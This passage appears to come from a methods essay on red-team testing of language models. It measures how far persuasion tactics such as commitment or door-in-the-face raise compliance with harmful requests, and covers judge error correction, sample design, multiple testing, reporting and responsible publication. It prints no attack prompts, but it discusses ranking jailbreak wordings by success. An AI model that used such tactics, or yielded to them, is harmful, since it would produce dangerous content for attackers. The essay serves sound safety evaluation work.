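Here *p̂* is the measured rate, *q*₁ is the share of real compliances that the judge labels correctly, and *q*₀ is the share of real refusals that it labels correctly. With the MLCommons error rates, *q*₁ is 0.829 and *q*₀ is 0.703. A measured compliance rate of 45.7% then becomes (0.457 + 0.703 − 1)/0.532, or 30%.

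If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the tactic, the corrected lift is the measured lift divided by 0.532. The margin of error is divided by the same number, so it nearly doubles. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small, as it is for a weak judge. Error rates measured on one model apply to another only if the judge makes the same errors on both, and the results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that it often won't.

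### How many wordings, requests and tries

Suppose that a tactic's lift varies with a standard deviation of 10 points from one wording to another and 15 points from one request to another. With *W* wordings, *R* requests, and *K* tries of each combination in each condition, the standard error of the average lift is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{10^2}{W} + \frac{15^2}{R} + \frac{s^2}{W R K}}$$

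The last term is the noise from the model's random choice of words. For compliance rates of 30% and 45%, *s*² is at most about 4,575 in squared percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Wordings | Requests | Tries | Conversations, tactic and control | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 120 | 13.4 |
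| 1 | 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 60 | 500 | 60,000 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 60 | 1 | 960 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 60 | 10 | 9,600 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 60 | 1 | 1,920 | 3.8 |

With eight wordings, 960 conversations give a more precise answer than 60,000 conversations with one wording. More tries reduce only the last term, so the standard error for a single wording cannot fall below 10. Miller makes the same point about benchmark questions. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

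Treating repeated replies as independent hides this problem. *GYROval* (2026) gives the usual formula for the design effect, the factor by which correlation reduces the effective number of replies. For *n* replies with a correlation of ρ, it is 1 + ρ(*n* − 1). If 500 replies to one prompt have a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 50.9, so they are worth about ten independent replies.

The example probably assumes too little variation between requests. On eight of Jordan's nine models, the true effect of door-in-the-face varied between requests with a standard deviation of 25 to 36 points. With a standard deviation of 30, the design with eight wordings and ten tries would have a standard error of 5.3 instead of 4.1, and adding requests would help more.

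A small pilot can't precisely estimate how much results vary between wordings of a tactic. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that three phrasings of a judge's instructions were too few for such an estimate, and the same arithmetic applies to tactics. If the results from three wordings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 5 to 63 points, assuming a normal distribution. With eight wordings and the same observed standard deviation, it is about 7 to 20 points.

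*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analyzing results with a statistical model that has crossed random effects, which treats test items as a sample from a larger set. Here the items are both the wordings and the requests. The model should also let the tactic's effect vary across them. Letting only the baseline vary amounts to assuming that the tactic works equally well for every wording and request, and the confidence interval will usually be too narrow. Eight wordings are still a small sample, so the evaluator should also use a method designed for few groups.

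### Testing forty tactics at once

If none of the 40 tactics has any effect and each is tested separately at the usual 5% level, an average of two will still appear to work. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by 40, so a tactic's result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00125.

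Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Jordan used it for the nine models. The p-value for Opus 4.8 was 0.0039, the seventh smallest, so Holm's method multiplied it by three, and the corrected value of 0.012 was still significant.

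Correction makes small effects harder to detect. With a standard error of 4.1 points, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a lift of about 12 points. With Bonferroni's correction for 40 tactics, the lift has to be about 17 points for the same chance of detection. Four of the seven Wharton lifts were 10 points or less, so a corrected test of this size would probably miss effects like those.

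How strictly to guard against false alarms depends on the purpose of the test. A claim that flattery works needs protection from them. Someone looking for failures to fix may be willing to follow up a few false leads, and can use a more lenient method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Showing that a failure exists doesn't require a significance test. To measure coverage, the evaluator takes the harmful replies that a person has checked, groups those that reveal the same weakness, and counts the groups.

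The largest measured lift will also tend to be an overestimate. Suppose all 40 tactics have a true lift of 5 points and the estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 5.1 points. The highest of the 40 estimates will be about 16 points on average. Before naming the most effective tactic, the evaluator should test the leading tactics again with new wordings and requests.

### Reporting a profile

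A single score would hide most of what such a test can show. The 36-point average for commitment in the Wharton study, for example, combines increases of 16 points on Haiku 4.5, 33 on GPT-5 mini and 60 on Gemini 3 Flash, according to Jordan. Commitment had the largest average effect of the seven principles but ranked fifth on Haiku, so a developer who relied on the average would prioritize the wrong principle for that model.

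The report should therefore give a row for each tactic on each model version, with these figures:

- compliance for the cold ask, the matched control and the tactic
- the lift over each baseline, with its confidence interval
- the spread of the lift across wordings
- the same results for harmless requests
- the rate of provider blocks
- the judges' error rates

The write-up should also give the dates of testing, because providers can change a model without changing its name. When two versions of a model receive the same prompts, Miller recommends comparing their results request by request. Some requests will usually be easy for both versions and others hard for both, and subtracting one version's result from the other's on each request removes that shared variation.

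### Cost

Testing 40 tactics with eight wordings each on 60 requests, with a matched control for every wording and one try per prompt, would take 38,400 conversations per model. Making each request cold ten times would add 600. The Wharton study used 42,000 conversations per model to test seven principles with one wording each. Harmless requests and controls for sequences would add to the total, but repeating each prompt 500 times adds far more conversations than covering a whole taxonomy does.

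People's time may be the tighter limit. Someone has to check each of the design's 320 prompt pairs, and labelling 50 replies for each tactic and 50 for its controls would take 4,000 labels per model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had 2,370 replies labelled in-house and the other 4,272 by a labelling company. It also reports that sending harmful requests to commercial models for judging often led to account suspensions, so evaluators should get the providers' permission first.

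One way to halve the number of conversations, to 19,200, is to screen all the tactics with four wordings and 30 requests, then run the full test with new prompts on the ten that look strongest. But the standard error in the screening would be about 8 points, so some tactics with a real lift of 10 points would not make the top ten. The report therefore shouldn't call the dropped tactics harmless.

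### Publishing without distributing attacks

Other researchers need to see the wordings to judge whether the controls match. The problems with the Wharton controls for reciprocity and social proof, for example, are visible only because Meincke and colleagues published a pair of prompts for each principle. But a set of effective wordings, ranked by success and attached to dangerous requests, would also help attackers.

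Separating the wordings from the requests removes part of the risk. The evaluator can publish the definitions, the coding instructions, the analysis code, the label for every reply, and examples of each tactic attached to harmless requests. The evaluator can send the most effective wordings to the developers first, and to other researchers on request. Harmful replies don't need to be public. Jordan plans to release the requests, the labels for each trial and the code, but not the models' replies to the harmful prompts.

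This arrangement is less transparent than full publication because readers have to trust that the private prompts resemble the public examples. An independent team could check this by coding a random sample of the private prompts and rerunning some of them. The private prompts will also be useful for testing the next version, since developers won't have trained on them.
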